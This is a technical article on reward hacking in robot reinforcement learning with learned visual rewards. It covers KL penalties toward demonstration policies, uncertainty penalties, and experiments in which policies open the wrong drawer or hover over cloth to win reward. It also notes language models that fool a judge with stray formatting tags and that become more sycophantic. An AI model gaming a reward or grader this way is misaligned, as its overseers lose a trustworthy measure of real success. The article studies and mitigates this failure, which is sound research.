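# Reward-uncertainty penalties and demonstration regularization for policies trained on learned visual rewards

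## How a policy comes to exploit a learned visual reward

A learned visual reward is a model that scores a robot's behavior from camera images or video, usually along with an instruction or a picture of the goal. Engineers use the score in reinforcement learning, where a robot practices a task and shifts toward the actions that score higher. Without such a model, someone has to write a reward function by hand for every task or watch and mark every attempt. But the score only approximates the true reward, which is what the designer actually wants, such as a folded cloth. Training makes high-scoring behavior more frequent, even when the model has overrated it. When that happens, the policy is exploiting the reward, which much of the literature calls reward hacking.

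Researchers have tried two broad defenses. One lowers the reward wherever the reward model is uncertain. The other keeps the robot close to behavior that a person has demonstrated.

### From imitation to reinforcement learning

A policy, written π, turns what the robot observes into a probability for each action it might take. Running the policy through one attempt produces a rollout τ, the sequence of images and actions from start to finish. The learned reward gives the rollout a score r̂(τ), often by adding up scores for single steps. Plain reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average score over its own rollouts:

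maximize E_{τ∼π}[ r̂(τ) ]

The true reward, r*(τ), is not in this expression. Designers measure it separately, from the simulator's internal state or by watching the robot.

Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, ran the whole process on a real robot arm. They compared two reward models, both trained on large collections of first-person video of people doing household chores. For each task, they steered the arm through 10 demonstrations and trained a demonstration policy to imitate them. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the arm's actions toward higher scores over 100 episodes, which took an hour to an hour and a half, while the reward model stayed frozen.

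### Kinds of visual reward

Scores from different reward models can mean different things. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 models by what their outputs indicate, such as whether a task is done or how far along it is.

Some rewards measure the distance to a goal image. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, built one called VIP. It is a neural network φ that turns each image into a list of numbers, and its training on video arranges those numbers so that frames draw closer to the final frame as a task proceeds. With S(o; g) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖, the reward for a step from image o_t to image o_{t+1} is

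R = S(o_{t+1}; g) − S(o_t; g),

which is positive when the new image lies closer to the goal image g. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *LIV*, extended the method to goals in words by placing sentences and images in the same space.

Learned visual rewards also commonly estimate task progress. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) presents a vision-language model of the same name, a network that processes images and text together. The model grades the video of a finished episode from 1 (no change toward the goal) to 5 (every requirement met). *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a model, also named after the paper, trained to return a probability of success for every frame, alongside an estimate of progress between 0 and 1.

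### What exploitation looks like

Verghese and Atkeson used VIP as one of two rewards on a robot arm. One task was to fold a square cloth corner to corner, and the goal image showed the gripper above the two stacked corners. In one run, the robot learned to move its gripper straight to the far corner and stop there, without grasping the cloth.

The formula for VIP's reward makes this unsurprising. Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel and the rewards over a rollout sum to S(o_T; g) − S(o_0; g), which is how much closer the last image is to the goal image than the first one was. This total doesn't depend on how the robot got there, so a rollout that ends with the gripper in the right place over a flat cloth can collect much of the reward for a fold.

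After practice with VIP, the robot folded the cloth in 8.3% of trials, down from 45% with the demonstration policy it started from. It also got worse at opening a microwave (from 45% to 23.3%) and at wiping a counter. The same training loop reached 73.3% on the cloth with the other reward, which compares the motion of task-relevant objects with motion predicted from human video, so the loop itself was not the problem. These figures are averages over three runs that varied widely, and some of VIP's declines may come from noisy rewards slowing the learning rather than from the policy exploiting a shortcut. On a simulated cabinet task with about twenty times as many training steps, VIP did as well as a hand-written reward.

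A general-purpose vision-language model, used as a reward without further training, can fail more completely. In a nut-assembly experiment reported in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. The model predicted success too early and too often, and the policy learned to trigger those predictions.

Exploitation also depends on how hard the optimizer searches. Ma and colleagues gave a planner in simulation more candidate action sequences to choose from at each step. With VIP as the reward, success rose from about 30% to 44%. With rewards built from other image networks, success often fell because the stronger planner was better at finding images that the reward scored too highly. Four years later, however, VIP misdirected a robot in a task involving a cloth, so a reward's resistance to one optimizer on one set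 of tasks is weak evidence that it will resist other optimizers or work on other tasks.

### Three sets of data

Advice to keep a policy "near the data" is ambiguous, because a typical project involves three distributions:

- the reward model's training data, the videos and labels from which r̂ comes;
- the demonstrations from which the demonstration policy comes;
- the rollouts that the policy produces during reinforcement learning, which change with every update.

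In work on language models, the first two often coincide at first. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats reward overoptimization as a distribution shift. Developers train the reward model on outputs of the initial policy, then apply it to a policy that keeps moving away from that starting point. In that setting, a policy that stays close to the initial policy also stays close to the reward model's training data.

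With visual rewards for robots, staying close to the demonstrations need not keep a policy close to the reward model's training data. VIP was trained on videos of people's hands in kitchens and workshops, with no robots. Even if a policy reproduces its ten robot demonstrations almost exactly, every image it produces will be unlike the videos VIP was trained on. Some of what the model learned does transfer. LIV also learned from human video alone, and Ma and colleagues found that its distances to the goal tend to shrink over successful robot videos. But when they used LIV's reward to plan actions in a simulated kitchen, the robot succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 20% after they tuned the model on recordings from that kitchen. Robometer narrows the gap by training on more than a million trajectories from humans and 21 kinds of robot body. Liang and colleagues, who developed it, still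 warn that reinforcement learning frequently exposes a reward model to failures far from anything in its training set.

The support of a dataset or policy is the set of situations and actions to which it gives non-negligible probability. The demonstrations and the reward model's training data each have their own support, so a penalty for leaving one does not directly discourage the policy from leaving the other.

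### Measuring distance with KL divergence

The most common measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy π₀, usually the demonstration policy. For outcomes x it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ_x π(x) ln[ π(x) / π₀(x) ],

the average, over what the new policy does, of the logarithm of how much more likely it has made each outcome.

Suppose the demonstration policy grasps the cloth in 90% of rollouts and skips the grasp in 10%, and training changes both to 50%. The KL divergence of the new policy from the demonstration policy is then 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51. If the new policy always skips the grasp, the divergence rises to ln 10, or about 2.3. If the demonstration policy had never skipped the grasp, the divergence of any new policy that sometimes did would be infinite. A finite KL divergence therefore confines a policy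 to the support of its reference, but it still allows large changes within that support. For example, a behavior that starts in 1% of rollouts can come to occur in all of them with a divergence of 4.6.

KL divergence also doesn't depend on whether a change improves the policy. Shifting two outcomes from a 90/10 split to 50/50 gives a divergence of 0.51, whether the outcome that becomes more common is a shortcut or a better way to fold.

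### Two kinds of error

A reward model can be wrong because it lacks data. When it scores an image unlike any in its training set, it extrapolates, and the score may be too high or too low more or less by chance. Statisticians call uncertainty due to a lack of data epistemic uncertainty. One way to estimate it is to train several reward models and check whether they give the same image different scores.

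Other errors occur on familiar kinds of footage. In a case study in *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a robot was told to place an onion in a big pot, but it put an egg on the pot and left the onion on the table. The correct grade was 1. RoboReward's smaller version gave 4 and its larger version gave 5, as did both sizes of the general model from which Lee and colleagues had built RoboReward. Footage of a robot arm moving food to a pot is ordinary for these models; Lee and colleagues illustrate their own training data with a pepper going into one. The four models' grades were within a point of each other, so a check for disagreement would have found little. This is a single example, and it comes from the developers of a competing model. But *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found the same class of error in Robometer's scores for rollouts from a drawer-opening policy, before any reinforcement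 learning against that reward.

*GIFT* (2026) similarly distinguishes misspecified robot rewards from rewards that are unreliable on novel inputs, but the two problems can overlap. The images of the egg and the pot were familiar, but that video paired with that instruction and a low grade may have been rare in training. Whether an uncertainty estimate detects such a case depends on if it responds to unusual pairings as well as unusual pictures.

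Better estimates based on the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the evaluators share; that takes outside information about quality. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write each evaluator's score as true quality plus an error. Adding some amount to the true quality and subtracting the same amount from every evaluator's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Their subject is language models that grade text, but the argument is arithmetic and also applies to video. Uncertainty penalties have to assume that this problem does not arise. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly assumes that the size of the reward's error has a bound that depends on the uncertainty. The egg on the pot is the sort of case that violates this assumption.

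### Why failures are missing from the data

Both kinds of error stem from a shortage of recorded failures. Robot time is expensive, failures can damage hardware, and researchers who collect data for imitation discard the bad attempts. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three current reward models against human judgments of real robot rollouts. For pairs of attempts at a simple pick-and-place task, the models' rankings matched those of the human evaluators 72% to 77% of the time. For tool use, they matched 52% to 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid and set it down without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards.

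A model trained on few failures has to extrapolate when a policy in training produces one, so it can make errors because of missing data. Systematic errors are harder to notice. In a collection of successes, the robot's arm always moves toward the object, time always passes and the task always gets done, so a model can fit the data well by rewarding movement and elapsed time. The most common test of progress models doesn't catch this because it checks whether scores rise over the course of successful demonstrations, and as the survey by Liang and colleagues points out, any score that rises with time will pass.

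Developers compensate with artificial failures. Lee and colleagues took videos of successes and either replaced the instruction with one the video does not satisfy or cut the video short. Without these additions, the average error of RoboReward's smaller version on their five-point benchmark grew from 0.85 to 1.45. But most of the benchmark's failures were made the same way, and on the portion with natural robot failures the additions made almost no difference (0.81 with them, 0.80 without). Tian and colleagues doubt that altered successes can substitute for real policy failures. They found that showing one of the models real failure videos with step-by-step scores improved its agreement with people by about ten percentage points on pouring and tool use.

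They also argue that good uncertainty estimates would not remove the need for bad data, because a model's false positive rate is defined by failures and is hard to calibrate from successes alone. This applies directly to uncertainty penalties, whose estimates usually come from the same success-heavy data as the reward.

### Two objectives

An uncertainty penalty changes what the policy maximizes to

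E_{τ∼π}[ r̂(τ) − λ u(τ) ],

where u(τ) estimates the reward model's uncertainty about a rollout and λ sets how much each unit of it costs. Demonstration regularization, in its KL form, maximizes

E_{τ∼π}[ r̂(τ) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Variants replace the KL term with a loss for failing to reproduce the demonstrated actions, or allow only a small learned correction to the demonstration policy. For the robot that parked its gripper over a flat cloth, the uncertainty penalty would have helped only if the reward model's uncertainty was high for that image. The KL penalty would have helped if the demonstration policy rarely parked the gripper there and β was large enough.

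Earlier work with VIP gives some reason to think that staying close to the demonstrations matters. Ma and colleagues used VIP to teach a real robot to fold a towel from about 20 demonstrations. They used the reward only to weight each demonstrated step during imitation, and the robot did not practice. It succeeded in nine of ten trials, compared with two of ten when all steps were weighted equally. The comparison with the cloth experiment is loose because the cameras and demonstrations differed, but a policy that never practices has little opportunity to discover that hovering over the corner yields a high reward.

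Once the policy does practice the shortcut, the KL penalty discourages it but does not rule it out. Suppose the reward model scores a skipped grasp at 0.9 and a proper one at 0.6. If the policy in the earlier example goes from skipping the grasp in one rollout out of ten to skipping it in one out of two, its average score rises by 0.12. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty for that change is 0.05, so the change still raises the training objective. A larger β would make the shortcut grow less, but it would also limit real improvement at the task. This leaves open whether staying near the data prevents exploitation or only delays it.

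## The KL penalty toward the demonstration policy

In the cloth example, increasing the share of rollouts that skip the grasp from 10% to 50% raised the training objective even after the KL penalty. At β = 0.1, the objective is highest when the policy skips the grasp in 69% of rollouts. The short calculation that gives this figure also shows which behaviors a penalized policy will adopt more often.

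### The exponential tilt

With the demonstration policy π₀ as reference, the objective is

J(π) = E_{τ∼π}[ r̂(τ) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Now take each rollout's probability under π₀ and multiply it by a factor that grows with its score:

π_β(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r̂(τ)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_τ π₀(τ) exp(r̂(τ)/β).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this definition for the score gives r̂(τ) = β ln[π_β(τ)/π₀(τ)] + β ln Z. When we put that into J(π), the terms containing π₀ cancel and leave

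J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π_β).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_β, so π_β is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof for whole trajectories. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) had already used the result to recast language model training as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as evidence.

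Statisticians call π_β an exponential tilt of π₀. The constant Z drops out of any comparison between two rollouts:

π_β(τ₁)/π_β(τ₂) = [π₀(τ₁)/π₀(τ₂)] × exp( [r̂(τ₁) − r̂(τ₂)]/β ).

The reward model scored a skipped grasp at 0.9 and a proper one at 0.6. With β = 0.1, the exponential factor is e³, or about 20, so the odds of skipping go from 1:9 to about 20:9, which is 69%. With β = 0.5 the factor is 1.8 and the share is 17%. No finite β removes the increase entirely. (*GARDO* (2025) uses the same ratio to explain reward hacking in image generators.)

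The derivation lets π be any distribution over rollouts, but a real robot policy controls only its actions. If a drawer sometimes sticks by chance, the policy cannot make it stick less often. Training may also stop before reaching the optimum, or the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy. The tilted distribution is therefore what an ideal optimizer would reach under the KL penalty, and experiments are needed to measure how close real training comes to it.

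### Which outcomes grow

Suppose we sort rollouts into classes, such as successes and failures of various kinds. Under the tilt, class c has the share

p_β(c) = p₀(c) × E_{π₀}[ exp(r̂/β) | c ] / E_{π₀}[ exp(r̂/β) ].

When β is large compared with the differences between scores, exp(r̂/β) is close to 1 + r̂/β, and the share becomes

p_β(c) ≈ p₀(c) × ( 1 + { E_{π₀}[r̂ | c] − E_{π₀}[r̂] } / β ).

Under this weak optimization, an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its mean reward exceeds the mean over all rollouts. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false beliefs. A bad outcome can therefore become more frequent even if it scores lower than the good one, as long as it scores above the average, which can be very low if most attempts make no progress.

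In this approximation, halving β doubles every change without reversing any. The rule still holds under stronger optimization, but the averages change. Differentiating ln p_β(c) with respect to 1/β gives E_{π_β}[r̂ | c] − E_{π_β}[r̂], the class's current mean reward minus the current overall mean. As low-scoring rollouts become less likely, the overall mean rises, and a class that used to be above it may fall below it and start to shrink. The reward and the reference policy determine this whole path, and β only sets how far along it the optimum lies.

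Strong optimization also gives more weight to exceptional scores. Shapira and colleagues show that rare, very high-scoring responses can reverse the direction of a change, even when responses of that kind score poorly on average.

### A worked example

Luo and colleagues recorded the numbers needed to try this on a robot. In their simulated task, the robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. They ran an initial policy, trained only by imitation, 512 times. It succeeded 88 times (17.2%). Another 72 rollouts (14.1%) were wrong-object failures, in which the robot opened the upper drawer further. The other 352 failed in other ways, mostly with little progress.

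Robometer gave the successes a mean score of 0.64 and the wrong-object failures 0.61. The mean over all rollouts was 0.32, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. Successes and wrong-object failures both score well above the overall mean, so by the weak-optimization rule both should become more frequent.

To see by how much, suppose that every rollout receives the mean score of its class. Real scores vary within a class, so the following table is only an illustration. At β = 0.5, for example, the three weights are 0.172 × e^{1.28} = 0.62 for success, 0.141 × e^{1.22} = 0.48 for wrong-object failures and 0.688 × e^{0.36} = 0.99 for other failures. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the new outcome shares. The last column is the KL divergence between the new and initial outcome shares, in nats (natural-log units).

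| β | Success | Wrong object | Other failure | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 17% | 14% | 69% | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 16% | 64% | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 23% | 47% | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 2% | 1.04 |

The success rate looks good in every row, even though the robot opens the wrong drawer more and more often. The strongest penalty in the table keeps both wrong-object failures and success near their starting levels.

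As β falls further, the wrong-object share peaks at about 37%, then declines to 4% at β = 0.01 because the overall mean score passes 0.61. This decline depends entirely on giving every success a score of 0.64 and every wrong-object failure 0.61, so it doesn't show that removing the penalty cures the problem. Under strong optimization, the highest individual scores matter more than the class means. In a second drawer study, Luo and colleagues ranked 20,992 rollouts by Robometer score, and 13 of the top 16 were wrong-object failures.

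### Training against the drawer rewards

Luo and colleagues then trained the policy, a diffusion policy that turns random noise into actions in steps, using a network called a denoiser. They adjusted all 252 million parameters of the denoiser with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, over 40 iterations of 126 episodes. The reward was Robometer's probability of success at the last of eight video frames. They measured the outcome independently from drawer positions in the simulator. As a control, they repeated the training with a ground-truth reward, which was how far the middle drawer had opened.

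These runs had no KL penalty toward the initial policy. The algorithm adjusted its learning rate to keep each new policy close to the previous one, which limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it ends up from the initial policy. The experiments therefore test whether the tilt explains which outcomes become more likely, but give only indirect evidence about the penalty.

Success and wrong-object failures both rose in all five Robometer runs, by an average of 10.2 and 10.9 percentage points respectively. With the ground-truth reward, success rose by an average of 13.9 points, and wrong-object failures rose by 1.6, which is within the margin of error. Luo and colleagues then added three runs for each reward. Across all eight runs per reward, Robometer produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than the ground truth, with a 95% margin of error of 3.3 points. The Robometer and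 ground-truth runs used the same task, initial policy and optimizer, so the difference comes from the reward.

It isn't peculiar to Robometer either. Three runs against the 8-billion-parameter version of RoboReward raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-object failures by 11.6.

The usual accuracy test would have given little warning. On the initial policy's rollouts, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. For wrong-object failures alone, the figure was 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. These were only 17% of all failures, though, and the figure for the rest was 91%, which kept the overall figure high.

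The second drawer study shows that most of the new wrong-object failures came from rollouts that had previously failed in other ways. It began with a different policy that had already had some training on learned rewards, and it compared rollouts from the same simulated starts before and after Robometer training. Across five runs, 302 of the other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Nearly equal numbers switched between success and wrong-object failure, 45 in one direction and 50 in the other. The table above shows the same pattern, with successes and wrong-object failures both increasing as rollouts that make no progress become less common.

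The tilt predicted the main directions of change correctly but underestimated how much wrong-object failures would grow. Luo and colleagues reweighted the first policy's 512 rollouts by their actual scores and chose β so that the average score rose as much as it had in training. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, while the measured increases over the eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. For the ground-truth reward, the calculation predicted that wrong-object failures would fall by 2.5 points, but they rose slightly.

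RoboReward's results differ from it even more. Successes and wrong-object failures had the same mean score, 0.95. If their individual scores had also been equal, the tilt would have kept the ratio of successes to wrong-object failures at 88 to 72 for every β. After training, however, wrong-object failures were more common than successes, at about 26% of rollouts compared with 23%.

Luo and colleagues point out that reweighting can only redistribute what the initial policy already does, while training can create new behavior. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, found another way training can depart from the tilt. They trained a very small language model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. For every β, the tilt preserves the initial proportion of wrong answers among accepted ones, which was about 13%. Training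 without a KL penalty reduced this share to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16%, and with a larger learning rate it rose by 60 percentage points. The difference disappeared when each problem had its own set of parameters.

This happens because one network serves all the problems. Rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on the others, where it is either rewarded again or displaced by better answers. The reward model scores opening the upper drawer as progress in episode after episode, so this action resembles the wrong answer that is accepted on many problems. The same mechanism could account for some of the growth beyond the tilt, but the drawer experiments don't isolate it.

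### On a physical robot

Luo and colleagues also ran the policies, without further training, on a Franka Research 3, a seven-jointed robot arm, in front of a cabinet that matched the simulated one in size and layout. They alternated among the initial policy, three Robometer-trained policies and three ground-truth policies, running 120 trials per condition.

The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the Robometer policies in 24.2%, and the ground-truth policies in 10.0%. The 14.2-point gap between the Robometer and ground-truth policies has a wide 95% interval, from about 4 to 25 points, but each of the three Robometer policies made the error more often than any ground-truth policy. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% for the Robometer policies and to 20.0% for the ground-truth policies.

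Because the policy was trained in simulation, these trials show that the error it learned there persists on the physical robot, but they don't show that training on the robot would have produced it. The reward scores give some evidence that it would have. When Luo and colleagues ran Robometer on videos of the initial policy's physical trials, wrong-object failures scored higher on average (0.59) than successes (0.34). The average across all trials was 0.10.

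### Predicting the result before training

The weak-optimization rule needs only rollouts of the initial policy, so it can serve as a test before training starts. Luo and colleagues tried this on a task where the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy. It mostly chose a cube by position regardless of color, so when the two cubes were swapped, it usually stacked the other one.

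This changes which outcomes need to be compared. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other rollout. Here, a policy that comes to favor one position produces more stacks of whichever cube is there and fewer of the other. Decoy stacks therefore replace target stacks, or the reverse, so the relevant comparison is between the scores of those two outcomes.

Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from the second position with either cube. Before training, Luo and colleagues fixed a prediction for each of three arrangements:

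| Arrangement | Prediction | Decoy stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | increase | 20% → 69% |
| Near-red decoy first, target second | no increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, decoy sometimes near-red and sometimes blue | no increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions held. In the arrangement where decoy stacks came to dominate, training on true success removed them. In the other two, training with Robometer raised success to 88% and 84%. So a reward model with the same flaw trained either a good policy or a very bad one, depending on how the cubes were arranged.

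In the last arrangement, half of the training episodes were the same as in the first, with the target in the less favored position and a near-red decoy in the other. The policy chose one position for both decoy colors. Robometer scored blue decoys very low, so the target's position earned a higher reward on average, and the policy stopped stacking decoys of either color. If the policy had treated the two colors separately, it would have chosen the near-red decoy more often, according to the rule.

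A prediction therefore depends on knowing what the policy can tell apart. When the target stood second, near-red decoy stacks scored about 0.52, well above the overall mean of 0.34. Someone who compared them with all rollouts, as on the drawer task, would have wrongly expected an increase.

Luo and colleagues propose the test as a routine check, in which researchers run the initial policy, label the outcomes, score every rollout, and reject the reward if wrong-object failures outscore the rollouts they compete with. The check was correct in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. It took 120 to 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. Its main weakness is that somebody must think of the failure in advance, and the initial policy must already commit it sometimes. The reward that led the robot to hover over the cloth might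 have passed the check if no early rollout had hovered there.

### Distance from the initial policy

If the reward points the wrong way, perhaps a short enough leash would still keep the damage small. Luo and colleagues measured how far their policies had moved. Each decision of the diffusion policy passes through five denoising steps, and each step adds Gaussian noise of the same size σ. The KL divergence for one decision is then

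Σ_k ‖μ(x_k) − μ₀(x_k)‖² / (2σ²),

where μ and μ₀ are the outputs of the new and the initial denoiser for the same noisy input x_k. For the five Robometer runs in the second drawer study, the averages were:

| Training iteration | KL per decision (nats) | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
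| 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

Wrong-object failures grew by between 1.5 and 2 points per nat throughout, including at the beginning. Stopping at iteration 10 would have avoided most of these failures, but also most of the improvement. The early policies appeared to add more wrong-object failures per new success, about two for every three compared with fewer than one for every two at the end, but the estimates are too noisy to rely on that difference.

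These are snapshots of the policy as training moved it further from the demonstration policy, not converged policies with different values of β. A policy trained to convergence under a penalty might have a different mix of outcomes at 1 nat, because the penalty would favor the changes that raise the learned reward most per nat.

The distance is also a poor measure of what a policy has learned. Robometer policies ended 2.46 nats per decision from the imitation-only starting point and ground-truth policies ended 2.33 away, but wrong-object failures rose by 10.2 points with Robometer and 1.9 with ground truth. Based on outcome shares alone, the change that Robometer training produced requires a divergence of only about 0.09 nats for a whole episode. The policies had moved more than 2 nats per decision over 75 decisions, so nearly all of that distance came from changes that didn't affect which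 drawer opened. A limit tight enough to rule out the wrong-object failures by itself would have stopped almost all learning.

### Changing the reward instead

Luo and colleagues also tried to correct the score. After each simulated episode, they returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position, rendered the eight video frames again and gave those to Robometer. If the robot had opened the upper drawer, the new frames showed the drawer in its original position, so the robot no longer appeared to have achieved anything.

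On the initial policy's rollouts, this re-rendered reward lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19. Successes averaged 0.61 and all rollouts 0.27, so these failures now scored below the overall mean. Repeating the earlier illustration with these numbers gives wrong-object shares of 13%, 11% and 1% at β = 2, 0.5 and 0.1, compared with 16%, 23% and 37% for the original reward. Relaxing the penalty over this range therefore makes the failure more common with the original reward but rarer with the re-rendered one.

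Training with the same optimizer, number of iterations and number of episodes confirmed this. In three drawer runs, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9, which matches the results with the ground-truth reward. In the stacking arrangement where training on Robometer had raised decoy stacks to 69%, the decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the Franka arm, the re-rendered policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies.

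Rendering the final scene a second time without moving anything back did not help. A cruder rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than a millimeter, did not help either. The robot had nudged another drawer by at least that much in 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, so training on the rule taught the policy to avoid the task, and successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512.

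The method needs a simulator that can put objects back, and it only removes credit for moving the wrong thing. It wouldn't change the score of a gripper that hovers over an unfolded cloth, because the gripper hasn't moved any unnamed object. But the experiment does separate the effect of changing the reward from the effect of limiting optimization. With optimization effort held fixed, changing the reward removed a failure that shorter training had only reduced in proportion to everything else.

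### Penalties and early stopping in language models

Whether a KL penalty does anything that an early stop would not is an older question. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied it in language models. They let a large "gold" reward model play the part of human judgment, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, and optimized policies against the proxies. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that the gold score followed

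R(d) = d (a − b ln d),

with a and b fitted to each setting. The score climbs, peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, which they compared to early stopping. At the same distance, penalized policies had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores. Gao and colleagues cautioned that the result might be sensitive to training settings, and they left the penalty out of their other experiments.

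The tilt helps explain the wider gap, because it earns the highest learned reward of any policy within a given KL distance. A policy trained with the penalty therefore raises its score efficiently, and it will exploit the reward model's errors where doing so raises the score most for a given increase in KL.

Some later work supports this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping training when a detector signaled reward hacking worked better than a KL penalty with the same standard reward model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a setup much like Gao's with newer models and left out the penalty by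 default because they saw no benefit from it.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer benefit. Models were trained on general instructions with and without a penalty, and every run was stopped early based on its win rate. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a win rate of 27.6% with the penalty and 21.7% without it, and a model twice that size reached 52.8% and 44.2%. Since the unpenalized runs were also stopped early, the penalty must have provided a benefit beyond that of early stopping.

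The contrast was starker for grade-school math with a small language model as judge, where the reward was easy to exploit. Without the penalty, a model that started at 37.5% accuracy learned to exploit the judge with stray brackets and formatting tags, and its accuracy fell to 1.9%. With the penalty, its accuracy rose to 55.5%. When a program checked the answers instead, the reward was mostly right. The penalty then brought no gain, and it lowered the smaller of two models' accuracy by about eight points.

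Even then, Ackermann and colleagues found that no fixed β worked as well on a summarization task as periodically resetting the reference policy to the current one. The resets raised a small model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. The tilt can't explain the improvement, because the ideal optimum after i rounds is the same as with a single penalty of β/i toward the original policy. Each reset just multiplies the policy by another factor of exp(r̂/β). Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to the path of training, which settles in regions where small changes to the policy hardly affect the score and where the reward model was more accurate.

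How far a policy can usefully move also depends on how much data the reward model has seen. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model each possible answer as having an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. For a reward model trained on M comparisons and a policy limited to a divergence of K, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

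σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond K ≈ ln(pM), extra distance brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. Ten times as many comparisons extend the useful distance by only ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The predicted shape fitted their experiments with language models closely.

In that model, every error comes from too few or too noisy comparisons. Robometer's error on the drawer task is different because it detects that a drawer has opened but not whether it is the one named in the instruction. With such a reward, training on more videos of the same kind would not let the policy move safely any further from the demonstration policy.

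### When the reference policy is too confident

In robotics, the reference is often a policy that has copied a small number of demonstrations, and it may assign almost all its probability to a single action in each situation. This problem is mostly absent in language models. For two Gaussian policies with the same standard deviation s and mean actions that differ by δ, the KL divergence is δ²/(2s²), so dividing s by ten makes the penalty for the same change in the robot's movement a hundred times as large.

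*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested how the spread of the reference policy's actions affects training. The experiment fixed the policy's average actions at a level that earned 60% of the best possible performance and varied only the spread around them. As the spread approached zero, the KL term and the training gradients exploded, and learning slowed or failed.

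A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the spread of the reference policy. If the reference is very narrow, even a small β can keep the robot so close to its demonstrations that it can't learn better ways of grasping, though it also blocks shortcuts. If engineers lower β to let the robot learn, they also weaken the penalty in situations where the reference is less certain, so shortcuts there incur little penalty.

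## What a limit on distance guarantees, and how distance is measured

Suppose training has raised the average learned reward and the policy is still within a known KL divergence of the demonstration policy. The rise may be partly real improvement and partly error. The error on a rollout τ is the learned reward minus the true reward, e(τ) = r̂(τ) − r*(τ). The average true reward has risen by the gain in average learned reward minus the growth in average error, so an upper bound on that growth gives a lower bound on the true gain.

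The simplest ceiling assumes only that all errors lie in a range of width 1. Moving a fraction t of the probability from some rollouts to others then changes the average error by at most t. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits t to √(KL/2), so

E_π[e] − E_π₀[e] ≤ √(KL/2).

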